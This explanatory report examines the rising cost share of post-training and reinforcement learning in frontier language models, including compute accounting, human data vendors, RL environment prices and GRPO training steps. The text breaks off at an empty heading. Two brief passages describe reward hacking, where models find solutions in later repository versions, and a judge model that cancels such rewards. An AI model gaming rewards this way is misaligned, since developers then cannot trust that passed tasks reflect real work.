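# The rising share of post-training and reinforcement learning in the cost of frontier AI models, and what it means for stolen weights

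## What goes into the cost of a frontier model

A frontier language model is a neural network that is among the most capable at reading and writing text and computer code when it is released. It is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Training has two broad parts. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. During post-training, the developer makes the base model usable with example answers, judgements about which answers are better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

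Post-training used to take a few percent of training compute. Some developers now report spending as much on it as on pretraining, or more. This matters for security as well as budgets, because an intruder who copies the weights after post-training gets the results of both stages. How much more those weights are worth than the base model's depends first on what post-training costs, which is hard to state as one number.

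### The stages and their files

Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models. One of the fullest public records comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory whose Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion weights. Ai2 released the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). These models are much smaller than frontier ones, so their costs do not carry over to frontier models, but their training stages follow a common order.

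Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model on raw text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers and code repositories, and the 32-billion-weight model was trained on 5.5 trillion of them. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more likely. The result is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, which takes up about 64 gigabytes for the 32-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. A checkpoint can also include the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume where it stopped. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the earlier Olmo 2 models, loaded both the weights and the optimizer state when it began its next stage of training. Running the model requires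 only the weights.

Continued pretraining, which many developers call mid-training, keeps the same next-token objective but changes the training data. Olmo 3 trained on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion that included long documents, so that the model could handle inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. The resulting file is the final base model. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, say that this stage strengthens chosen skills while preserving general ones, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. Ai2 deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training, so an Olmo 3 base model already contains some of what a reader might expect only post-training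 to add.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers that people or other models have written for a set of prompts. The resulting checkpoint answers a question, where a base model might just continue the text. For its "Think" reasoning models, Ai2 used examples with long reasoning before the answer.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two or more answers is better. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the classic recipe, in which the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. This produces two sets of weights, but only the language model's are needed to answer users. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which was used to train Olmo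 3, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly on the pairs of answers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with a test suite. The model generates many attempts, or rollouts, at each task. The checker scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Most of the text in this stage is therefore the model's own output. The tasks and checkers are stored in separate files from the finished model.

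Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. In the Olmo 2 study, SFT started from the mid-training endpoint, DPO from the SFT model, the first round of RLVR from the DPO model, and the second round from the result of the first. These stages change the values of the weights but not their number, so the last checkpoint is about as large as the base model and runs without any of the earlier files. It can be much more capable, however. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 43.8 for the 32-billion-parameter base model and 96.2 for Olmo 3.1 Think, the strongest reasoning model they built on it. The two scores come from different test suites, so the gap is only a rough indication of the improvement.

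Not every model passes through every stage. Ai2 also released a variant, RL-Zero, that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

### One model, many shares

The post-training share is the cost of post-training divided by the total cost of training. This definition leaves open the unit of cost, which items count as post-training, and whether "training" means only the run that produced the released model or all the developer's work leading to that model.

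Olmo 3 is a good test of how much these choices matter, because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measured GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for one hour) for each stage. The table below shows shares calculated from those GPU-hours, except in the first row, which uses the elapsed days that Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Measure and scope | Post-training / total | Share |
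|---|---|---|
| Days on the cluster, first 32B Think model | 9 / 56 | 16% |
| GPU-hours, final runs for 32B Think | 114,631 / 1,217,473 | 9.4% |
| The same, with the "thinking" SFT moved to the base model | 96,561 / 1,217,473 | 7.9% |
| GPU-hours, final runs for all Olmo 3 models | 138,382 / 1,485,329 | 9.3% |
| GPU-hours, final runs and development, all models | 1,779,534 / 8,335,040 | 21% |

The first row is also a share of the dollar cost. Ettinger and colleagues price the project at $2.75 million, which is the rent on 1,024 chips at $2 an hour for all 56 days, whether or not every chip was busy. Many chips were idle during post-training, when some of the DPO jobs ran on only 64 chips each. That stage also stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable, and its nine days include trial runs at different settings and repeated testing. A developer who reserves a cluster pays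 for all of this, but a count of GPU-hours in the final runs leaves it out.

Counting arithmetic, by contrast, lowers RLVR's share. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and for a model of fixed size, training FLOP rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed. The part of the RLVR system that updates the weights processed about 18.7 billion tokens for 32B Think, about 0.3% of the 5.5 trillion in pretraining, yet RLVR as a whole used 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining did. Generating the rollouts adds FLOP that this token count leaves out, but far too few to close the gap. The same amount of arithmetic can take more chip time in RLVR, because generating rollouts uses a chip's capacity less fully than pretraining does.

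The post-training share also depends on what counts as post-training. Morrison and colleagues assign the "thinking" SFT to the shared base, since both the reasoning models and the ordinary instruction-following models build on it. The more usual definition counts it as post-training, which raises the share by one and a half percentage points for 32B Think. For 32B Instruct, which had very little post-training of its own, the share rises from 0.6% to 2.2%.

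Data is the larger omission. Ai2 spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different kind of chip to generate synthetic examples and filter tasks for post-training. Morrison and colleagues count those hours separately because the chips are not comparable, but they convert everything to carbon emissions, which in their method depend only on electricity use. By that measure, the synthetic data accounts for 675 tonnes, more than all the final training runs together (647 tonnes), and including it in post-training raises the share from about 7% to about 55%. The 55% figure is rough because the power draw of the data-generating chips is an assumption and some of the data may never have reached a final run. Even so, the decision to include this data changes the Olmo 3 share more than any other single choice.

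A count of FLOP or GPU-hours does not include the cost of data that people write or judge, because that cost is wages. Only a share measured in dollars can include it, and many published shares are not in dollars.

### Final run or whole development

The last row of the table includes development compute, which covers experiments, recipe comparisons, and failed runs. Development made up 82% of Ai2's GPU-hours. It accounted for 68% of the hours in pretraining and more than 90% in every post-training stage, because a final DPO or RLVR run uses little compute compared with all the variants the team tried first. The post-training share therefore more than doubles when development is counted along with the final runs.

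Authors do not always distinguish between the two scopes. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier Ai2 study, put the impact of development at about 50% of that of training, or about a third of the combined total. Morrison and colleagues cite the same result as about 50% of total compute. The choice of scope can also change which of two models ranks as using more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computing behind AI models, judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the older GPT-4.5 in its final run, but probably more over its whole development.

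For commercial developers, the best evidence on total research and development (R&D) compute spending is an Epoch AI study from March 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). It compared three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 22.6% of the $141 million spent by the Chinese company MiniMax, and 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai, also a Chinese company. Total R&D compute therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had assumed 1.2 to 4 times, and Olmo 3, at 5.6 times, is also above that range.

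Companies do not report spending model by model, so Denain and Wu had to match periods to releases. They assumed that the money goes out about a quarter before a model appears. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 is therefore set against the models it released in calendar 2025, and Z.ai's periods follow the same rule. For most models they then turned an estimate of FLOP into dollars:

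cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP on the assumed chip cost about $2.2 million at 25% utilisation and two and a half times as much at 10%.

The error bars are wide because almost every input is a guess within a range. Denain and Wu let the hourly price vary from $1.50 to $3.00 and pretraining utilisation from 15% to 35%. In each simulation they apply the same price and utilisation draws to all the models, so the errors do not average out. A single product can also dominate a company's figure. Their estimate for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 runs from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. They call this a lower bound because the denominator still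 includes the research spending on Hailuo.

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is no firmer. It is based on press reports of investor documents, which relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. The reports gave $1 billion of research compute, amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so entered $2 billion for 2024. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The run would cost $130 million with every input at its low end and $1.2 billion with every input at its high end.

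Final runs probably still account for a minority of the spending despite these caveats, because the central estimates are so far below half. However, the study does not provide a post-training share, because its final runs combine pretraining and post-training, and the split between them is among its weakest inputs. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu give the utilisation of reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix, a difference that would change the dollar cost of that stage severalfold.

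Newer disclosures have not settled the matter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but the company does not disclose how it separates these uses from the rest. Counting staff costs would further increase the total from which shares are calculated. Epoch AI lists $48 million in staff costs and $142 million in research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and $72 million and $183 million, respectively, for Z.ai in the first half of that year, although not all of those employees worked on research.

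An invented budget shows how far apart honest answers can be. Suppose that a developer spends $420 million on a model, leaving staff aside:

| | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $60 million | $20 million |
| Human data | none | $20 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | $160 million | $160 million |

Post-training accounts for $20 million of the $80 million spent on compute for the final run, or 25%. Its share is $40 million of $100 million, or 40%, when human data is included, and $200 million of $420 million, or 48%, over the whole development. An analyst who takes the $20 million for final-run post-training compute from one document and the $420 million total from another will get 5%.

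## What human feedback, expert labour and training tasks cost

The $20 million of human data in that example is a round figure that covers very different purchases. A developer may pay someone to pick the better of two chatbot answers, a lawyer to write a reference answer and a marking scheme, or a software firm to build a working imitation of Slack. Prices differ by several orders of magnitude. The contracts are private, so most of the public evidence comes from interviews, leaked accounts and vendors' announcements.

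### Preference comparisons

OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic form of preference training. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's 2022 forerunner, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the whole set held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, each between two answers, but only 27,540 written examples.

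Neither company published a price per comparison, but wages allow a rough estimate. If a worker earning $20 an hour takes five minutes per comparison, each one costs $1.67 in labour, and 1.4 million cost $2.3 million. If a specialist earning $45 an hour takes 15 minutes, the same number costs about $16 million. These times and wages are assumptions, but under either set the cost is small compared with a frontier training budget.

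Comparisons have also declined relative to other kinds of data. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who runs the agent and environment products at the data vendor Scale AI, said that more than half of Scale's training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier. These figures cover only one vendor, which had by then lost several of its largest customers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

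### Expert answers and grading rubrics

As models improved, developers needed better-qualified people to correct them. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the Kenyan workers whose labelling helped make ChatGPT less toxic earned under $2 an hour. By August 2024, the founder of one AI start-up was telling Goldman that the data he needed had gone from middle-school level to expert level in a couple of years. Another executive complained about having to pay lawyers to do labelling.

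These experts design tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what should earn a reward, and some also grade the model's attempts, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis. For work that no program can check, such as a legal memo, the reward often comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader (usually another model) uses to mark the answer. People still write most rubrics, though a few companies are trying to have models write them.

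Expert contracts typically last at least a quarter and can be part-time or full-time. Pay varies by profession. A recruiter called Crossing Hurdles offered copywriting work from $45 an hour, according to a magazine feature excerpted by the news digest beSpacific. The developer pays more than the expert earns because the vendor adds its own charge. Contractors receive 60% to 70% of what the vendor Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, a July 2026 article relaying Bloomberg's reporting. At that share, a task that takes a $45-an-hour writer eight hours would earn the writer $360 and cost the developer around $550.

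Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, a test of more than 1,000 tasks in 44 occupations that OpenAI built with experts who had 14 years of experience on average. Many of the tasks take a person several hours. OpenAI uses GDPval to measure models rather than train them, but the same sort of contractor writes the training tasks.

Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business. At $45 an hour, that would buy almost 90,000 hours of work a day, but doctors and lawyers presumably earn more, so the true number would be smaller.

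Vendors are also moving from selling hours to selling finished products. Snorkel AI supplies complete datasets and environments and does not charge for labour, its chief executive said in Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (September 2026). He said this lets the company pay experts more while protecting its margins. Inc. Russia, citing a TechCrunch report of August 2026, gives a gross margin of 80% to 90% on the ready-made data that the vendor Micro1 sells to several customers. Once a vendor stops billing by the hour, the price of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much labour went into it.

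AI labs also hire some expert labour directly instead of through vendors. xAI has employed "AI tutors" since its launch, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house human data team to avoid vendors' margins. If this spending is visible to outsiders at all, it would be under staff costs.

### RL environments

An RL environment, as Barber and Denain define it, consists of the actions a model can take (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the simulated surroundings that determine what those actions do. They gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. A task adds an instruction and a grader. In an imitation of Excel, for instance, the instruction may be to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such imitation can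 hold hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one because setting up a copy of a code repository is fairly cheap.

The prices below come mainly from those interviews and from Kourabi and Patel. The figure for the best coding tasks is more recent and comes from SemiAnalysis staff, who gave it in a podcast recorded in July 2026. 许 reported on the podcast in Chinese in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*.

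| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Top software engineering task | over $10,000 | 许 |
| Contract with one vendor | often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

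Most of these figures come from only a few people. One interviewee gave the $300,000 figure for the replica, and two founders gave the exclusivity premium, though *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, ChinaTalk's November 2026 investigation into sales of training data to China, also reports that American developers pay up to four or five times more for an exclusive product. The range for a typical task is more reliable because several interviewees agreed on it.

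Checking helps explain why one exercise costs a few hundred dollars. Models can earn the reward without doing the work, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the same repository, and one founder told Barber and Denain that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. The task also has to be hard but possible. If no attempt succeeds, the vendor may need a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. The interviewees found experts easy enough to hire, but managing them and controlling quality was the bottleneck. One researcher worried about contractors secretly using a language model to do the work.

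Many coding tasks cost far less because developers can collect them automatically. Kourabi and Patel use SWE-rebench, a public collection, as an example. Its pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub and keeps those that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model then writes the installation instructions, and the pipeline runs the tests. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before has broken. That leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests at the start. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. The programmers who wrote the fixes and tests did most of the human work, and AI developers pay them nothing for it. For private code, however, Kourabi and Patel believe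 that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups to get their unpublished repositories.

Buying habits differ between developers. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic has been the first customer of dozens of new environment companies. It probably wants many suppliers so that competition brings prices down. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. It has bought hundreds of simulated websites at $20,000 each, or $2 million per hundred. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information describes contracts worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. She says individual teams or researchers sign some of them, while at OpenAI a central data team manages the vendors.

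The Information also reported the largest sum on record for one buyer. According to Barber and Denain, it reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. No later account confirms that Anthropic spent this amount. At the usual task prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The upper end is hard to believe, because Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 of compute on each task during reinforcement learning. At that rate, 5 million tasks would require $12 billion of compute, about three times what Anthropic reportedly spent on training in all of 2025. If Anthropic did spend the money, it more likely bought expensive tasks and elaborate replicas, or kept many of the tasks in reserve.

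### What the vendors earn

Vendor revenue shows the same market from the seller's side. Most recent figures are annualised, which means the company multiplies its latest month's revenue by twelve. For a fast-growing business, the result is well above what it has actually taken in. Mercor's chief executive announced annualised revenue of $2 billion in the summer of 2026, double the figure of four months earlier. Its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That was more than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from developers of foundation models.

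In July 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that Mercor, Surge AI and Handshake each had revenue above $1 billion a year. It put several reinforcement learning environment companies that were barely a year old at around $100 million each.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | annualised, mid-2026 | Outlook Business |
| Surge AI | over $1 billion | annualised, July 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
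| Handshake | over $1 billion | annualised, July 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| Micro1 | $500 million | annualised, August 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million | annualised, September 2026 | Reuters |
| Fleet, Mechanize, AfterQuery | about $100 million each | annualised, July 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
| Scale AI | over $1.4 billion | 2024 | Kourabi and Patel |

After Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, several other developers mostly stopped giving Scale work because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were asking for. Scale's 2024 figure is also in dispute, since Bloomberg put its revenue for that year at about $870 million. Including Turing, an older vendor that now sells simulated websites as well as human-labelled data, would raise the total.

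Excluding Scale and Turing, the companies in the table have a combined gross revenue of a little over $5 billion a year. Gross revenue is the right measure here because developers pay the whole invoice, however vendors and contractors split it. Contractors appear to receive 60% to 70%. Inc. Russia writes that vendors keep that share, but its own net figure for Micro1, $150 million to $200 million out of $500 million, fits only if the share goes to contractors. Mercor's accounts are consistent with this. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it told investors to expect 46% in 2027.

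The best-known industry-wide estimate is that AI developers spent more than $10 billion on human data in 2025. It comes from *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), a report for The Verge, and is a rough figure from investors and industry insiders. An entry for the Online Journalism Awards repeats it in wording that could be read as describing Mercor's own sales, but that can't be right because Mercor earned less than $614 million that year.

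The $10 billion estimate looks high for 2025. Surge's revenue was running at close to $1 billion a year around the end of 2025, Scale had hoped for $2 billion before the Meta deal, and Handshake had not yet reached $1 billion. Together with Mercor, they come to less than half of the estimate. In-house teams and dozens of smaller vendors could fill part of the gap. The estimate is more plausible for 2026. 许 reports that SemiAnalysis expects developers' budgets for environment data alone to be well above $10 billion this year, although the same article also gives $10 billion as the figure for all training data.

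None of this spending is certain to last. Palazzolo doubts that the vendors have any durable advantage over one another, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a security breach in March 2026. Investors are more confident. Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier.

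### Did human data cost three times as much as compute?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, makes the strongest claim about how the cost of human data compares with the cost of compute. It compares the estimated 2024 revenues of major data labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the published compute costs of leading models released that year. The models it names are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. The companies' combined revenues are about 3.1 times the models' combined compute costs.

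The two totals cover different things. A vendor's annual revenue includes data for models that failed, for models released the following year and for customers that train no frontier models, such as makers of self-driving cars. Scale AI sold to all the large developers in 2024, including Google, but Zhu and Kang name no Google models, so the numerator may include Google's data purchases while the denominator leaves out its compute. On the other hand, the ratio would be higher if it included the wages of in-house data teams, which appear in no vendor's revenue, or if it used the higher figure for Scale instead of the $870 million that Zhu and Kang quote.

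Zhu and Kang's denominator includes only the final run of each model. In their footnotes, they define the compute cost as marginal and exclude infrastructure and the research that comes before training. Readers could easily take the title and conclusion to cover more than the final run.

An independent estimate suggests that the ratio of 3.1 is at least possible on these terms. Oxford Economics (2025), in work that Scale AI commissioned, valued the US data annotation market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. Dividing by 3.1 gives $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion for the compute in the final runs. Denain and Wu's central estimate for OpenAI's final runs alone that year was a little under $0.5 billion, so several developers together could have spent that much.

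The growth figure accompanying the ratio deserves less trust. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while compute costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the jump to Mercor, whose annualised revenue went from $1 million to $100 million. That adds at most $99 million to the industry's total, about a ninth of what Scale alone earned in 2024 on the lower estimate, so it cannot have multiplied the total by 88. The figure probably averages the growth of individual companies in some way, which would give a tiny start-up as much weight as an established vendor.

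Zhu and Kang also work through two models whose developers published both the compute cost and the amount of data. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning and $500,000 of compute. At $100 a sample, the data would have cost:

140,000 × $100 = $14 million, or 28 times the compute

SkyRL-SQL, a small model that turns questions into database queries, was trained on 600 examples using $360 of compute. At $100 per example, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

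In both cases the $100 a sample is an assumption, which Zhu and Kang make conditional on a person having labelled each sample. They argue that even if the figure is ten times too high, data would still cost about 3 and 17 times as much as compute. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption could be off by more than that. For MiniMax-M1, data and compute would cost the same at $3.57 a sample. The average could plausibly be lower, because mathematics problems with known answers are easy to produce and a pipeline like SWE-rebench's collects coding tasks with almost no new human work.

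MiniMax's accounts rule out the highest prices but not Zhu and Kang's. At the $2,000 that a frontier developer might pay for a task, 140,000 samples would cost $280 million. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's total expenses for the first nine months of 2025 at $314 million, of which only $86 million was for things other than compute and staff. The $14 million data bill implied by Zhu and Kang's price would fit within that $86 million.

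MiniMax-M1 is also an imperfect guide to the frontier because its $500,000 covered only the reinforcement learning, not the base model, and came to just $3.57 of compute per sample. Mechanize estimates $2,400 per task for current training. Compute spending per task affects the ratio of data cost to compute cost more than any other number in the calculation. At $2,400, a task that costs $200 to $2,000 costs less than the compute used to train on it, giving a ratio of 0.08 to 0.83. Only the most expensive tasks cost more than their compute, with a $10,000 task costing about four times as much. Mechanize has a commercial reason to estimate compute high, because a high figure makes saving money on tasks look unwise. But its estimate would have to be several hundred times too high for frontier training to resemble MiniMax-M1 in compute per task.

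### Set against all research compute

The ratio falls sharply once experiments and failed runs enter the denominator. Multiplying Zhu and Kang's 3.1 by the shares that Denain and Wu found for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, in that order, gives:

| Final runs as a share of research compute | Human data ÷ final runs | Human data ÷ all research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| 12.3% | 3.1 | 0.38 |
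| 22.6% | 3.1 | 0.70 |

Only the first row covers the same year as Zhu and Kang, and no one knows whether the other American developers resembled OpenAI, but all three results are below one. The market estimate is consistent with this: OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, as much as Oxford Economics' upper figure for all annotation customers in the United States combined.

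Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures in The Information. Projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation imply expenses of $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion went on training models, which Epoch AI treats as research compute. A reported gross margin of 40% implies another $2.7 billion for serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covers staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls the breakdown somewhat speculative because it depends on second-hand reports and on projections from December.

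Anthropic's expense breakdown does not list human data separately. If human data had cost 3.1 times as much as research compute, the bill would have been $12.7 billion, more than the company's total expenses. If data spending falls within the $2.9 billion remainder, it is at most 0.71 times research compute, and that maximum would leave nothing for salaries. Some data spending could instead be part of the $4.1 billion counted as research compute, since press reports of "training" costs do not always separate chips from data, but that would not bring the ratio close to 3.1.

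The $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments is a more realistic example. It equals 24% of the $4.1 billion in research compute. If Anthropic's final runs took the same share of its research compute as at the three companies above, they cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion, and the environments would cost 1.1 to 2.5 times as much as those runs. Data may therefore cost more than the run that produced a model, but only about a quarter as much as all the computing that led to it.

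The periods do not quite match, because the environment budget was for the year from September 2025, during which compute spending rose quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. The right percentage for environments is therefore probably well below 24%, although including other human data would raise it somewhat. Using OpenAI, whose research compute they expect to cost around $19 billion in 2026, Barber and Denain similarly judge that environment spending remains a fraction of compute.

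Even when human data costs only a quarter as much as the final-run compute, it raises the post-training share, and it does so most when post-training uses little of that compute. In the invented $420 million budget, it raised the share from 25% to 40%. If half of the compute had gone to post-training, the same data would have raised the share only from 50% to 60%.

### What a developer can use again

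Zhu and Kang count each year's data revenue as a cost of that year's models, but data bought for one model can remain useful for later ones. How long it does depends on what was bought. Pretraining compute, by contrast, produces one base model, although OpenAI built several generations of models on GPT-4o's base model.

Preference comparisons go out of date fastest. They record which of an older model's answers people preferred, and a newer model makes different mistakes. A reward model becomes unreliable on kinds of answer it has not seen, so Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in weekly batches and kept adding answers from the latest version. The old comparisons still provide some information about what people like, but the developer has to keep buying new ones.

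Developers can train later models on the same expert answers until a model writes equally well without them. Data also goes out of date as facts change, and Goldman reports that companies must relabel it over time to keep it current. Rubrics stay useful for longer than comparisons because they list what a good answer must contain, so developers can use them to grade any model's attempt. They stop being useful once the model meets every criterion.

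Simulated software lasts longest. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI buys its imitation websites once and reuses them for later models, and that records of earlier attempts go back into other stages such as mid-training. The tasks inside the software don't stay useful as long. The usual algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted an initial success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task at around 70%. A stronger base model starts closer to that upper limit on all the old tasks, so the developer has to commission harder ones. A $300,000 replica used for three generations of a model costs $100,000 per generation, plus the cost of a new set of tasks each time.

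Resale also spreads the cost of an environment across companies, since a vendor can sell another copy at practically no extra cost. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies selling to Chinese developers, whose purchases total roughly half a billion dollars. Some of those developers reportedly ask for exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought. Vendors have reason to sell quickly, because an environment loses value as models improve and as strong models become able to generate similar material. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the small environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, which would limit resale. Without such a contract, a later buyer pays a quarter or a fifth of the exclusive price for an environment whose faults the first customer has already found.

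## Why reinforcement learning uses so much compute

A developer can use the same task to train several models, but each new model has to make its own attempts. Mechanize estimates that these attempts and the learning from them take $2,400 of compute per task. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the model learns by predicting every token in it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model first has to generate the text, often more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, and it usually receives only one grade for the whole attempt.

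### One training step

RLVR repeats the same cycle hundreds or thousands of times, and each cycle, or step, starts with a batch of tasks. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to solve chess puzzles, using 256 puzzles per step. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle, so each step required 2,048 attempts, or rollouts. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. In a coding task, an attempt is a long exchange in which the model issues commands, a sandbox (an isolated copy of the task's software) runs them, and the model reads the results.

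A grader then scores the attempts. For Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, separate services run tests on code, compare mathematical answers and have another language model mark free-form text, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). Some developers also check for cheating. When Reflection, an American AI company, trained its Beam model, a judge model reviewed software attempts that had passed their tests and could cancel the reward (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)).

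The next operation is the update. Shen and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Reflection used a similar method. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score gives the passes an advantage of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, with a limit on the size of each update. Many recipes also penalise the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself, which requires running the copy on all the same tokens.

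When all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero, so the model can't learn from a task it never solves. If it solves a task 2% of the time, about the lowest rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept, eight independent attempts will all fail 85% of the time, and 64 will all fail 27% of the time. Learning from hard tasks therefore takes many attempts. Reflection cut several million candidate tasks to nearly one million, partly to remove those that were too hard or too easy. Its main training jobs still made more than 80 million attempts, roughly 80 per task.

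Finally, the trainer (the chips that compute the update) sends the new weights to the generators (the chips that write the attempts). Beam has 501.3 billion weights, which take about a terabyte at two bytes each, and Reflection sent a new set after every update. The generators copied the weights directly from the trainer's memory because saving and reloading a file each time would have been slower.

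### Counting the arithmetic

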